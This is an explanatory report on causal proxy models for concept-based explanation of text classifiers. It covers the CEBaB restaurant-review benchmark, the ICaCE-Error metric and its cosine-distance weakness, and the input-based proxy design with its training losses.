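# Causal proxy models for explaining neural networks: input-based and hidden-state designs

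## What is a causal proxy model, and what problem does it address?

A causal proxy model is a neural network trained to explain another neural network. It copies the other network's outputs on real inputs and predicts what that network would output if one property of the input, such as a restaurant review's verdict on the service, had been different. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method and tested it on text classifiers. The explained model, whose weights stay frozen, is usually called N, and the proxy is called P.

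The test case was a classifier, N, that takes a restaurant review and outputs a score for each rating from one to five stars. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) illustrate *CEBaB*, the set of edited reviews used in those tests, with a toy example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose N gives this review four stars, which matches its label. The question is how much the bad service lowered N's rating.

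The size of an effect depends on what the review is compared with. In the toy example, the label rises to five stars if the waiter is friendly or if the review leaves the waiter out, so the rudeness lowers the rating by one star in both comparisons. But the label drops to two stars if the lobster is terrible and to three if the review leaves the lobster out. These labels are human ratings. N may give service more weight than people do, or almost none, so explaining N requires finding out how N's own scores would change.

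### Why correlations and probes do not answer the question

One could compare N's average output on reviews that complain about the service with its average on reviews that praise it. Abraham and colleagues test this estimate, among others, under the name CONEXP (for conditional expectation). The estimate is the same for every review because it uses only the concept and its two values. It also mixes the effect of service with the effect of whatever tends to accompany bad service.

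For example, suppose N outputs two stars when the food is bad and five when it is good, regardless of what the review says about service. Suppose also that 80% of bad-service reviews complain about the food, compared with 20% of good-service reviews. N then averages 2.6 stars on bad-service reviews and 4.4 on good-service reviews. Comparing these averages gives an estimated service effect of 1.8 stars, although the true effect of service on N's output is zero.

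Researchers can look inside a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the network's hidden states, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. If a probe recovers the verdict on service, then N encodes that verdict, but the verdict may not affect the stars. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this problem to how probes are trained. Researchers train the network once, then train the probe separately on what the network produces, so the probe's accuracy describes the hidden states but not what the network does with them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. This can also happen in networks that weren't built to demonstrate it, because a hidden state can hold leftovers from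 earlier processing that no later layer uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the inner workings of networks, points out. Some of the studies that Belinkov reviews conclude that probes can find information the network uses, but a probe alone cannot show whether the network uses what it finds.

Attribution methods, which score how much each word or hidden unit contributed to an output, measure a causal quantity. But Abraham and colleagues note that these scores are hard to tie to concepts that do not reduce to simple properties of the input. A complaint about service, for example, may be one adjective or a long story about a forgotten order.

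### The missing text

A causal graph makes clear what an answer would take. It starts with U, the state of the world: a particular person's experience of a particular restaurant. U influences the text through a set of concepts, $C_1$ to $C_k$. In the restaurant data these are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each is positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means that the review does not express it. A further factor V covers the rest of what shapes the writing, such as the writer's vocabulary and taste for detail. Together they produce the text X, which goes into N:

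$$U \rightarrow (C_1, \dots, C_k) \rightarrow X \leftarrow V, \qquad X \rightarrow \mathcal{N}(X)$$

The graph also shows that the misleading correlation arises because one state of the world can affect several concepts at once. For example, understaffing at a restaurant on a Saturday night can cause both cold food and slow service.

A concept intervention sets one concept $C_i$ to a new value $c'$ and holds all else equal. The diner, the evening, the other concepts and the manner of writing stay as they were. If $x_{u,v}$ is the review that the diner wrote, then $x_{u,v}^{C_i \leftarrow c'}$ is the counterfactual text, the review that the same diner would have written had only that concept been different. The effect of the change on N is

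$$\mathcal{N}\left(x_{u,v}^{C_i \leftarrow c'}\right) - \mathcal{N}\left(x_{u,v}\right)$$

which for the five-star classifier is a list of five differences, one per rating. This subtraction answers the question about the rude waiter.

Nobody can carry it out exactly, because the diner had one waiter and wrote one review, so nobody has the first text. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For any single case, we see the outcome under the condition that actually held, but not under the alternative. If a patient took a drug, for example, we can't observe what would have happened to that patient without it. Wu and colleagues see explaining text classifiers as a version of the same problem.

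Geiger and colleagues call neural networks closed and controlled systems, in which the usual obstacles of causal inference do not arise. This is true from the text X onwards, where an experimenter can run N on any text as often as she likes, read every hidden value and overwrite any of them. But the question about service starts with the diner, and she cannot experiment on the steps between the diner and the text. If she had the counterfactual text, she could answer the question with a single run of N.

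Many explanation methods therefore use no counterfactual texts. Wu and colleagues instead use approximate counterfactuals, real texts that stand in for the true ones, which nobody can observe. A person can write one by editing the original review, or a researcher can pick another existing review whose labels fit. Neither text is exactly what the diner would have written, but Wu and colleagues assume that such texts are close enough to learn from.

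### The proxy and its relation to distillation

The proxy P is trained on two kinds of example. Given an ordinary review, P must reproduce N's output. Given a review and a concept change, P must reproduce N's output on an approximate counterfactual, a second text that reflects the change. After training, P can predict how N would respond to a specified change in a new review without seeing a counterfactual text. The two designs differ in how they give P the change. The input-based proxy (CPM_IN) uses a special token at the end of the text. In the hidden-state proxy (CPM_HI), the experimenter replaces part of P's hidden state with the values that P computes on another review in which the concept has the desired value.

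The first kind of example is ordinary knowledge distillation, the training of a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave it the form that most later work follows. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

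$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so small differences among the unlikely classes become visible. The student learns to match these "soft targets", which carry a good deal of information. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after normal training and 74 when it was also trained to match the soft targets of a large network, which made 67. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

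"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" aims to produce a small network, the student, that performs well. It recommends an extra training term that rewards the student for predicting the true label, because when the student cannot match its teacher exactly, erring towards the correct answer helps. But this term makes the student less useful for explaining the teacher, N. If N misclassifies a review, a student that classifies it correctly is a better classifier but no longer shows how N behaves.

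To study a model, researchers can fit a second model, called a surrogate, to its outputs. Surrogates are often simple enough to read directly. The S-Learner, one of the methods in Abraham and colleagues' comparison, is a logistic regression that predicts N's output from the review's concept labels, and its weights show what each concept contributes. In the original causal proxy experiments, by contrast, each proxy P began as a copy of N, with the same architecture and weights, so P is as complicated as N. Researchers can use P to answer "what if" questions about a concept without the missing counterfactual text, but they may not be able to understand how P arrives at its answers.

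### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Claims that a proxy is "good" or "faithful" can refer to any of four things.

| Property | What it compares | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | The proxy's predictions with the true labels | Macro-F1, which averages a score for precision and recall over the classes |
| Factual agreement | P's outputs with N's on unchanged texts | Share of texts on which both pick the same class, or the distance between their outputs |
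| Counterfactual fidelity | The effect that P predicts for a concept change with the effect on N | ICaCE-Error, an average distance; lower is better |
| Readability of the internals | Parts of P's hidden state with concepts a person can name | No single score; experiments on what each part does |

Even in plain distillation, a student model can perform a task well without closely matching its teacher's outputs on factual inputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to imitate teachers of identical architecture, so a perfect copy was possible in principle. With a small network and plenty of data on handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. With a larger network and a harder set of photographs, agreement was far lower. More data brought the student closer to its teacher but made it less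 accurate, because the imperfect copy had been outperforming the teacher. Stanton and colleagues also warn against treating agreement as evidence of copying. Two models with 75% and 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if neither was trained to imitate the other.

The gap also appears in language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models into students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured the correlation between the students' accuracy and their agreement with the teacher. The correlation was clearly negative on two of six mathematical tasks (−0.63 and −0.37). They found no reliable correlation on the other four or on eight commonsense reasoning tasks. So we can infer little from a proxy's accuracy about how closely it tracks N.

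Agreement on real texts does not guarantee counterfactual fidelity either. Suppose the made-up model N, whose output depends only on food, has a student whose output depends only on service, with two stars for bad service and five for good. In the sample described above, the two agree on eight reviews in ten, and they would agree on every review if bad food and bad service always went together. Yet if the waiter becomes friendly and the food stays bad, N's rating stays the same while the student's rises by three stars. Training on reviews where the two complaints coincide cannot correct this, which is why the second kind of training example is needed.

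Readability can fail even when a network's outputs are all correct. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a tiny network that computes logical "and" correctly on all four possible inputs. They tested the natural reading of it, that one hidden unit stands for the first input and another for the second, by replacing a hidden unit's value with the value it takes on a different input. The output matched that reading in only 81.25% of swaps, so the reading was partly false. A causal proxy could likewise predict N's reactions well while its hidden states remained hard to read, so this report keeps the four terms separate.

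### Origin

Wu and colleagues released their preprint in September 2022 and published *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023. Besides distillation, the method draws on the causal analysis of hidden states that Geiger and colleagues set out in 2021, in which an experimenter swaps hidden values between inputs to learn what those values do. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues turned that test into a training method that rewards a network when its hidden parts behave like the variables of a causal model written by a person.

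Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) had already combined the two lines of work in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*. They swapped corresponding hidden states in both teacher and student, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's altered output. A six-layer student trained this way reached a perplexity of 13.45 on held-out text, against 15.69 after standard distillation (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts missing words, so lower is better). Their aim was a better small model, whereas a causal proxy model is meant to explain N. The proxy learns to reproduce N's output on an approximate counterfactual, so the experimenter doesn't need to read or change N's hidden states during training. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) is among the later work that combines distillation with concept-based causal explanation.

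## Where do the training examples come from, and how is an explanation scored?

Training a causal proxy requires pairs of texts, each consisting of a real review and a version of it with one concept changed. Review datasets rarely contain such pairs, so Wu and colleagues took theirs from CEBaB (the Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark), which Abraham and colleagues built to compare explanation methods. Wu and colleagues also used CEBaB to score the finished proxies, because they could run N on both texts of a held-out pair and measure how much its output changed.

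### How crowdworkers built CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from OpenTable, a restaurant-booking website, and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them. Each worker received a review and a goal, such as making the verdict on the food negative or hiding the verdict on the service, and had to leave everything else unchanged. These edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

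Workers then labelled every text, both originals and edits. Five people marked each of the four concepts as positive, negative or unknown, and five people rated the whole text from one to five stars. A label is the majority label if at least three of the five chose it. By that standard, 99% of the edits achieved their goal, and 88% of the texts have a majority star rating.

These labels show how much each concept matters to human readers. When the food goes from negative to positive, the human rating rises by 1.84 stars on average. The same change adds 0.98 stars for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. Abraham and colleagues made the same calculation for a classifier built on the language model BERT, using the rating the classifier scored highest. Its averages were 1.90 stars for food, 1.42 for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise. They describe the two sets of averages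 as well aligned, which is true for food and noise, but the classifier's average for service is almost half a star higher than the human one. An explanation of this classifier should reflect that difference for individual reviews as well as on average.

### The inclusive and exclusive training sets

Abraham and colleagues divided the texts into training, development and test sets. They kept all versions of a review in the same set so that a classifier wouldn't be tested on a light rewrite of something it had seen in training. If any version of a review lacked a majority label, they put all its versions in the training set. The development and test sets therefore contain only reviews on which most labellers agreed, and scores on them may not carry over to more ambiguous reviews.

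The training set comes in two versions. The inclusive version has 11,728 texts, including the originals and all their edits. The exclusive version has 1,755, because it keeps only one text from each family of an original and its edits. A classifier trained on the inclusive set could learn the effect of service directly by comparing the same review with a rude waiter and with a friendly one, each with its own star rating. Such pairs are rare outside purpose-built datasets, so Abraham and colleagues trained the models to be explained on the exclusive set. This lowers task performance somewhat. BERT's Macro-F1 on the test set is 0.70 after exclusive training and 0.73 after inclusive training. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, scores 0.60 and 0.68.

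N was therefore never trained on two versions of the same review. The proxy P is trained on such pairs, from which it learns how N responds.

### Pairs from human edits

In a human-created pair, both texts come from the same original review and differ in the label of one concept. A pair can consist of the original and an edit, or of two edits. In the toy example from CEBaB, one worker edits the review to call the lobster terrible, and another removes the lobster from the review. Those two edits form a pair in which the food label goes from negative to unknown. Wu and colleagues use each pair in both directions, so P also trains on the change from unknown to negative. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* reports 19,684 training pairs from all the edits in the inclusive set.

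For each pair, P has to reproduce N's output on the second text, so this step doesn't use the human star ratings. If N predicts five stars for a review that every person would give two, P has to learn to predict five.

### Pairs from matching labels

Few datasets have as many human edits as CEBaB, and edits cost money (workers earned $0.25 per edit). Wu and colleagues therefore also tried pairs that require no human edits. For each review, they searched the training texts for another review with the same labels on three of the concepts and a different label on the fourth, and used this "metadata-sampled" text as the approximate counterfactual. The 1,755 texts of the exclusive set yielded 74,574 pairs, because one review can match many others. The method needs concept labels, but Wu and colleagues point out that many real datasets already have them, including the OpenTable reviews behind CEBaB.

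The trouble is that a sampled text comes from another diner who ate another meal and has another way of writing. In the causal graph of the previous section, the state of the world U and the writing factor V have both changed, and only the labels of three concepts have stayed the same. If $x$ is the original review, $x^{C_i \leftarrow c'}$ the true counterfactual and $s$ the sampled text, the shift in N's output splits into two parts:

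$$\mathcal{N}(s) - \mathcal{N}(x) = \underbrace{\mathcal{N}(x^{C_i \leftarrow c'}) - \mathcal{N}(x)}_{\text{effect of the concept}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{N}(s) - \mathcal{N}(x^{C_i \leftarrow c'})}_{\text{everything else that differs}}$$

Matching the labels does not make the last part zero, because a "positive" food label covers both a decent meal and an exceptional one. The four concepts also leave out prices, the choice of dishes and the writer's overall opinion of the restaurant.

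One of the sampled pairs printed by Wu and colleagues shows how large this part can be. The intended change is in service, from unknown to positive. The original review praises the food but calls the restaurant "a terrible place for lunch or dinner". Its sampled partner praises the food and the service, and its writer "would recommend this restaurant and will return". If N rates the second review much higher, the good service and the replacement of "terrible" with a recommendation may both have contributed, but the training example attributes the whole rise to service.

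Sampling also limits what P can learn about individual reviews. The search uses only a review's labels, so two reviews with the same labels draw their partners from the same pool, however different their wording. Since P has no information about which partner the search will pick, the best it can do is predict something close to N's average output over the pool, which is the same for both reviews. A proxy that fitted the sampled pairs perfectly would therefore estimate the effect for a type of review, not for a particular review. Real proxies may still reflect some of a review's own details, since each starts as a copy of N and stops training early. Human edits avoid this problem because each one keeps most of the details of a particular review.

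In the sampled setting, Wu and colleagues also use null-effect pairs, in which the second text is identical to the first. N's output is the same for both, so P must give the same prediction with the intervention as without it. This is like setting a concept to the value it already has; for example, if the service is already bad, making it bad should change nothing. Null-effect pairs are the only sampled pairs free of stray differences. Without them, every intervention in P's training would be paired with a different text, and P could learn to shift its output whenever there was an intervention.

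### Measuring the effect of a concept

To score an explanation, researchers need a number for what actually happened to N. Abraham and colleagues define the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) for a diner's experience $u$, the review $x_u$ that came of it, and a concept $C$ that changes to $c'$:

$$\text{ICaCE}_{\mathcal{N}}(x_u, c') = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{N}(x) \mid do(C = c',\ U = u)\right] - \mathcal{N}(x_u)$$

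The "do" means that we intervene to set the concept to $c'$, rather than select reviews in which it already happens to be $c'$. The first term is an average because one experience could lead to many reviews, depending on the writer's mood and choice of words.

Nobody can compute that average, for the reasons given in the previous section. Abraham and colleagues replace it with N's output on a single human edit, which the formulas mark with a tilde:

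$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}}_{\mathcal{N}}(x, \tilde{x}^{C_i \leftarrow c'}) = \mathcal{N}(\tilde{x}^{C_i \leftarrow c'}) - \mathcal{N}(x)$$

An explanation method $\mathcal{E}$ has to predict this list of differences from the original review and the name of the change, without the edited text. Its ICaCE-Error is the average distance between prediction and measurement over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of test pairs:

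$$\text{ICaCE-Error}(\mathcal{E}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,\, \tilde{x}) \in \mathcal{D}} \text{Dist}\left(\widehat{\text{ICaCE}}_{\mathcal{N}}(x, \tilde{x}),\ \mathcal{E}(x;\, C_i \leftarrow c')\right)$$

The test pairs are always human edits, even when the proxy was trained on sampled texts. For both proxy designs, the predicted effect is P's output under the intervention minus N's output on the unchanged review.

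Abraham and colleagues use three distances. If $e$ is the measured list of differences and $\hat{e}$ the predicted one, then

$$\text{L2} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert, \qquad \text{Cosine} = 1 - \frac{e \cdot \hat{e}}{\lVert e \rVert\, \lVert \hat{e} \rVert}, \qquad \text{NormDiff} = \big|\, \lVert e \rVert - \lVert \hat{e} \rVert\, \big|$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a list treated as an arrow in space (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two arrows, so an error in either direction or length raises it. Cosine distance depends only on direction. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. If a method predicts every change at half its true size, its cosine distance is still 0. NormDiff compares only the lengths, so a method that predicts a large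 rise in the rating instead of an equally large fall can score a perfect 0. Lower is better for all three.

### A worked example

A reviewer liked the restaurant, and an edit changes the review to say that the service was terrible. The network N assigns a probability to each star rating, and the proxy P predicts the probabilities that N will assign to the edited review. The numbers below are invented.

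| Rating | N on the original | N on the edit | Measured effect | P's prediction | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0.02 | 0.20 | +0.18 | 0.15 | +0.13 |
| 2 stars | 0.08 | 0.45 | +0.37 | 0.40 | +0.32 |
| 3 stars | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 4 stars | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| 5 stars | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | −0.17 |

For L2, subtracting the predicted effects from the measured ones gives 0.05, 0.05, −0.05, −0.04 and −0.01. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0092, and the square root is about 0.096. For NormDiff, the measured effect has a length of 0.617 and the predicted effect 0.550, so the difference is about 0.067. For cosine distance, multiplying the two effects entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.337. Dividing that by both lengths gives 0.993, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a distance of about 0.007.

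P predicts the direction of the change almost exactly but slightly underestimates its size. N's average star rating falls from 3.78 to 2.27, while P predicts a fall to 2.48. ICaCE-Error is the average of such distances over all the test pairs.

### A random review as an explanation

A score needs a point of comparison: how well would a method do if it knew nothing about the concept change? In an appendix, Wu and colleagues report a baseline that comes close to this. They pick a training text at random, run N on it, and treat the result as if it were N's output on the edited review:

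$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{random}}(x;\, C_i \leftarrow c') = \mathcal{N}(s^{\text{random}}) - \mathcal{N}(x)$$

The random text is unrelated to the review or the requested change. For each distance, the table compares the random baseline's score with the best score from any method in Abraham and colleagues' original comparison, as listed in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are language models with 12 layers each. Wu and colleagues ran the random baseline twice, with results that differ by at most 0.01, and the table shows the run from the sampled setting.

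| Explained model | Cosine: best earlier | Cosine: random text | L2: best earlier | L2: random text | NormDiff: best earlier | NormDiff: random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| LSTM | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The random text scores better than the best earlier method on cosine distance for all four models. It scores worse on L2 and NormDiff for all four, as one would expect. The paper's main comparison leaves out the random text, and Wu and colleagues do not comment on its cosine scores.

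A possible reason is that the measured effect and the random prediction both subtract $\mathcal{N}(x)$, the first from N's output on the edit and the second from N's output on some other text. This shared term pulls the two arrows towards the same direction. In the invented example, N gave the original a probability of 0.50 for four stars. Most other reviews would get less than that, so the entry for four stars tends to be negative in both lists, whatever the other review is about. Suppose the random text is a lukewarm review for which N's probabilities are 0.05, 0.20, 0.55, 0.17 and 0.03. The cosine distance is then about 0.27, which looks respectable, but the L2 distance is 0.43, more than four times P's.

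A short calculation gives the size of the advantage. Write $a$, $x$ and $r$ for N's outputs on the edit, the original and the random text, and suppose that they are independent draws from one distribution with total variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a - x)\cdot(r - x)\right] = \sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert a - x \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert r - x \rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

so the cosine is roughly $\sigma^2 / 2\sigma^2$, or one half, and the cosine distance is about 0.5. Real edits are not independent of their originals, so this is only an approximation, but the observed values of 0.53 to 0.57 are close to it.

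Two other results fit this account. Abraham and colleagues used a random baseline, the difference between two random lists of probabilities. It shares no term with the measured effect, and its cosine distance is 1.00 for all four models. Wu and colleagues tested a BERT proxy with random weights, whose predicted effect also had $\mathcal{N}(x)$ subtracted from it. Its cosine distance was 0.52, even though it was useless as a classifier, with a Macro-F1 of 0.08.

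The shared term doesn't explain everything. Wu and colleagues also tested a text whose labels match those of the edited review on all four concepts. This should be a better guess than a random text, and for BERT its NormDiff (0.44) is clearly better. But its cosine distance is 0.60, or 0.56 in the setting with human edits, both worse than the random text's 0.53. This may be because N often gives the matched text nearly the same output as the original. The predicted effect is then very small and its direction mostly accidental, yet cosine distance counts it as heavily as a large effect.

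A cosine distance of 1 is therefore the wrong baseline for any method that subtracts $\mathcal{N}(x)$ from its prediction. For BERT, such a method can reach 0.53 without using any information about the requested change. The proxies' cosine scores, which range from 0.35 to 0.50, are better than the random text's, but some are better by much less than their lead over the earlier methods suggests. Cosine distance is also a poor way to compare methods of different kinds. CONEXP, for example, predicts the difference between two group averages and never subtracts the output for the individual review, so it doesn't benefit from the shared term. L2 is the safer measure because a random text scores badly on it and it reflects both the direction and the size of an effect.

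The choice of distance also affected training, because Wu and colleagues used each proxy's cosine distance on the development set to decide when to stop. For one BERT proxy whose progress they plotted, L2 and NormDiff were still improving when cosine distance was lowest. A different stopping rule might have produced proxies with better L2 scores.

### What a low error leaves open

The measured effect depends on a single human edit, and people sometimes change more than the instructions name. In a random sample of edit pairs printed by Abraham and colleagues, one pair is meant to change ambiance from negative to unknown. Its two texts are "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of five labellers found no verdict on ambiance in the second text, so the pair meets the requirements. The human rating rises from one star to five, whereas this kind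 of change raises it by 0.91 stars on average. If N's rating also rises by four stars, the benchmark records all four as the effect of no longer criticising the ambiance. A method that predicted a rise of one star would receive a large error, even though its answer is closer to the effect of the ambiance change alone.

Abraham and colleagues tested how much edits vary by comparing 176 pairs of edits, each pair made from the same review with the same goal. Most pairs differ by at most one star in their majority rating, and most differ only slightly in their average rating, so the researchers conclude that the noise has no major impact. But one star is not small here, because people raise a rating by about that much when bad service becomes good. The test also compares human ratings rather than N's outputs, so it does not establish how low an ICaCE-Error can go. Even a method that predicted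 the true effect perfectly would not score zero, because its prediction would differ from the effect of the particular edit a worker wrote.

A proxy trained on human edits may also gain an advantage from learning the editors' shared habits, which has little to do with explaining N. The workers who wrote the training edits followed the same instructions as those who wrote the test edits, and some wrote both. Abraham and colleagues found that a model mostly could not recognise individual workers from their texts, but that check would not reveal habits the workers share, such as deleting a complaint instead of rewriting it. P could learn to predict N's response to that style of editing, which might differ from N's response to the review a diner would really have written.

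ICaCE-Error uses only texts and output scores, not P's hidden state. Two proxies that make the same predictions therefore get the same error, even if one keeps the verdict on service in a single identifiable slice of its hidden state and the other spreads it over thousands of values mixed with everything else. Researchers can also score a method that has no proxy, such as asking a language model to rewrite the review and then running N on the result. To find out where a proxy holds the verdict on service, they have to intervene on its hidden state.

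## How does the input-based design work?

In the input-based design, one extra token at the end of the review indicates a concept change to the proxy, P. P is otherwise an ordinary classifier, and its training is close to ordinary distillation.

### One token for each concept value

P starts as an exact copy of N, so before training the two give the same output on every review. Training changes only P. N must stay frozen because it supplies the targets and because changing it would change the model being explained.

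A language model such as BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Wu and colleagues add a new token for every concept value that an intervention can set. CEBaB has four concepts with three values each, so there are twelve new tokens. For example, one stands for "set service to negative" and another for "set noise to unknown". In the formulas, $t_{C_i \leftarrow c'}$, or $t$ for short, stands for such a token. The numbers for each new token start out random, and training adjusts them along with P's other weights. With 19,684 pairs of human edits, each token appears in about 1,640 pairs on average.

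The token specifies only the new value. "Set service to negative" applies both to a review that praises the waiter and to one that never mentions service, so P must infer the original value from the text.

An English sentence can't reliably do the same job as the new token, because it may contradict the rest of the review. If we add "The service was terrible" to a review that praises the waiter, N may respond differently to the contradiction than it would to a plain complaint. The new token has no meaning before training, so P can learn to treat it as replacing the verdict on service instead of adding a second one.

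### The two losses

Each training example pairs an original review $x$ with its approximate counterfactual $\tilde{x}$. N runs on both texts. P runs on the original twice, once as it stands and once with the token at the end. Two losses then compare the outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}} = \text{CE}_S\big(\mathcal{N}(x),\ \mathcal{P}(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IN}} = \text{CE}_S\big(\mathcal{N}(\tilde{x}),\ \mathcal{P}(x;\, t_{C_i \leftarrow c'})\big)$$

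The first loss is the usual distillation loss, which keeps P's output on the unchanged review close to N's. The second trains P to predict N's output on the counterfactual text when P is given only the original review and the token.

$\text{CE}_S$ is a smoothed cross-entropy, which Wu and colleagues take from Hinton and colleagues' work on distillation. It softens both sets of probabilities with a temperature, here 2, and then measures how badly P's match N's:

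$$\text{CE}_S = -\sum_k q_k^{\mathcal{N}} \log q_k^{\mathcal{P}}$$

where $q_k^{\mathcal{N}}$ and $q_k^{\mathcal{P}}$ are the softened probabilities for the rating of $k$ stars. A temperature of 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The loss is lowest when the two sets match.

After an editor changed the invented review from the previous section to describe the service as terrible, N gave the five ratings probabilities of 0.20, 0.45, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02. Softening turns these into 0.22, 0.33, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.07, which more than triples the probability of five stars. If P at first ignores the token and repeats N's output on the original review, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IN}}$ is 1.85. With P's prediction from the worked example, it is 1.51, and the lowest possible value for this pair is 1.50.

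P trains on a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}} + 3 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{IN}}$$

P starts as a copy of N, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}}$ has almost no effect at first, and nearly all the changes to P's weights come from $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IN}}$. As the weights change, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}}$ begins to penalize P when its ratings of unchanged reviews differ from N's.

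### Training settings

The two proxy designs share most of their settings, which *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* lists in an appendix.

| Setting | Input-based proxy | Hidden-state proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | N's | N's |
| Maximum passes through the data | 30 | 30 |
| Temperature | 2 | 2 |
| Weights of factual and counterfactual losses | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 (plus a third loss) |
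| Longest input, in tokens | 128 | 128 |
| Dropout (share of values zeroed at random in training) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Initial learning rate, falling steadily to zero | 0.00005 | 0.00008 (0.001 for the LSTM) |
| Pairs per training step | 128 | 256 |
| Steps between checks on the development set | 50 | 10 |

Training ends early if cosine distance doesn't improve for 20 checks in a row. That takes 1,000 steps for the input-based proxy, or about six and a half passes through the human-edited pairs, and 200 steps for the hidden-state proxy, or about two and a half passes. The input-based proxy can therefore train much longer without improving before it is stopped, which could partly explain a small difference between the two designs' scores.

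The input-based proxy uses a standard fine-tuning setup because the intervention happens in the input, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Causal-Proxy-Model* (2022), a catalogue entry that reproduces the notes to the researchers' code.

### From a prediction to an explanation

To find the effect of a change on N, the experimenter appends the matching token to the review, runs P, and subtracts N's output on the unchanged review:

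$$\mathcal{E}(x;\, C_i \leftarrow c') = \mathcal{P}(x;\, t_{C_i \leftarrow c'}) - \mathcal{N}(x)$$

In the worked example, P predicts a probability of 0.12 for four stars when the token "set service to negative" is added to the invented review. N gives four stars a probability of 0.50 for the unchanged review, so the predicted effect on that rating is −0.38. Over all five ratings, the proxy predicts that terrible service would lower N's average rating by 1.30 stars. Editing the review itself lowered the average by 1.51 stars.

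P supplies only the counterfactual half of this explanation, since the factual half is N's actual output. The same term also appears in the measured effect, so it cancels when we compare the two:

$$\big[\mathcal{N}(\tilde{x}) - \mathcal{N}(x)\big] - \big[\mathcal{P}(x; t) - \mathcal{N}(x)\big] = \mathcal{N}(\tilde{x}) - \mathcal{P}(x; t)$$

The L2 version of ICaCE-Error is therefore the distance between P's prediction and N's output on the edited review. It does not depend on P's output on the unchanged review, so a proxy could lose all factual agreement with N and still get a perfect score if its predictions with the token were right. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}}$ may still help indirectly by keeping P close to N, but Wu and colleagues did not train an input-based proxy without it, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

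One could instead subtract P's own output on the unchanged review. Suppose P rates a review 0.3 stars too high both with and without the token. The two errors would cancel in $\mathcal{P}(x;t) - \mathcal{P}(x)$, whereas the formula above leaves the 0.3-star error in the explanation. But N's output is exact, so using it removes one of the two places where P can be wrong. Which choice works better depends on whether P's errors with and without the token tend to be similar.

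The formula can also give a nonzero effect when the concept already has the requested value, because nothing in the subtraction guarantees zero. Sampled training pairs include null-effect pairs, but the human-edited set has none, so a proxy trained on that set encounters the token only in reviews whose service was positive or unknown. It may well lower the rating of a review that already complains about the waiter, and the benchmark would not detect this because every test pair involves a real change of label.

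### What makes the design convenient

Wu and colleagues call the input-based proxy the conceptually simpler of the two designs. It doesn't require choosing which layer of the network should hold a concept or how much of that layer to set aside, a choice that matters a good deal in the hidden-state design.

The input-based design also needs no source input when it explains a review. In the hidden-state design, the experimenter must pick a second review to supply the replacement values, and the choice can change the answer. The input-based proxy always gives the same answer for the same review and token. Each of the four concepts can change to either of its two other values, so each review allows eight changes. One run of N and eight runs of P are enough to estimate the effects of all eight.

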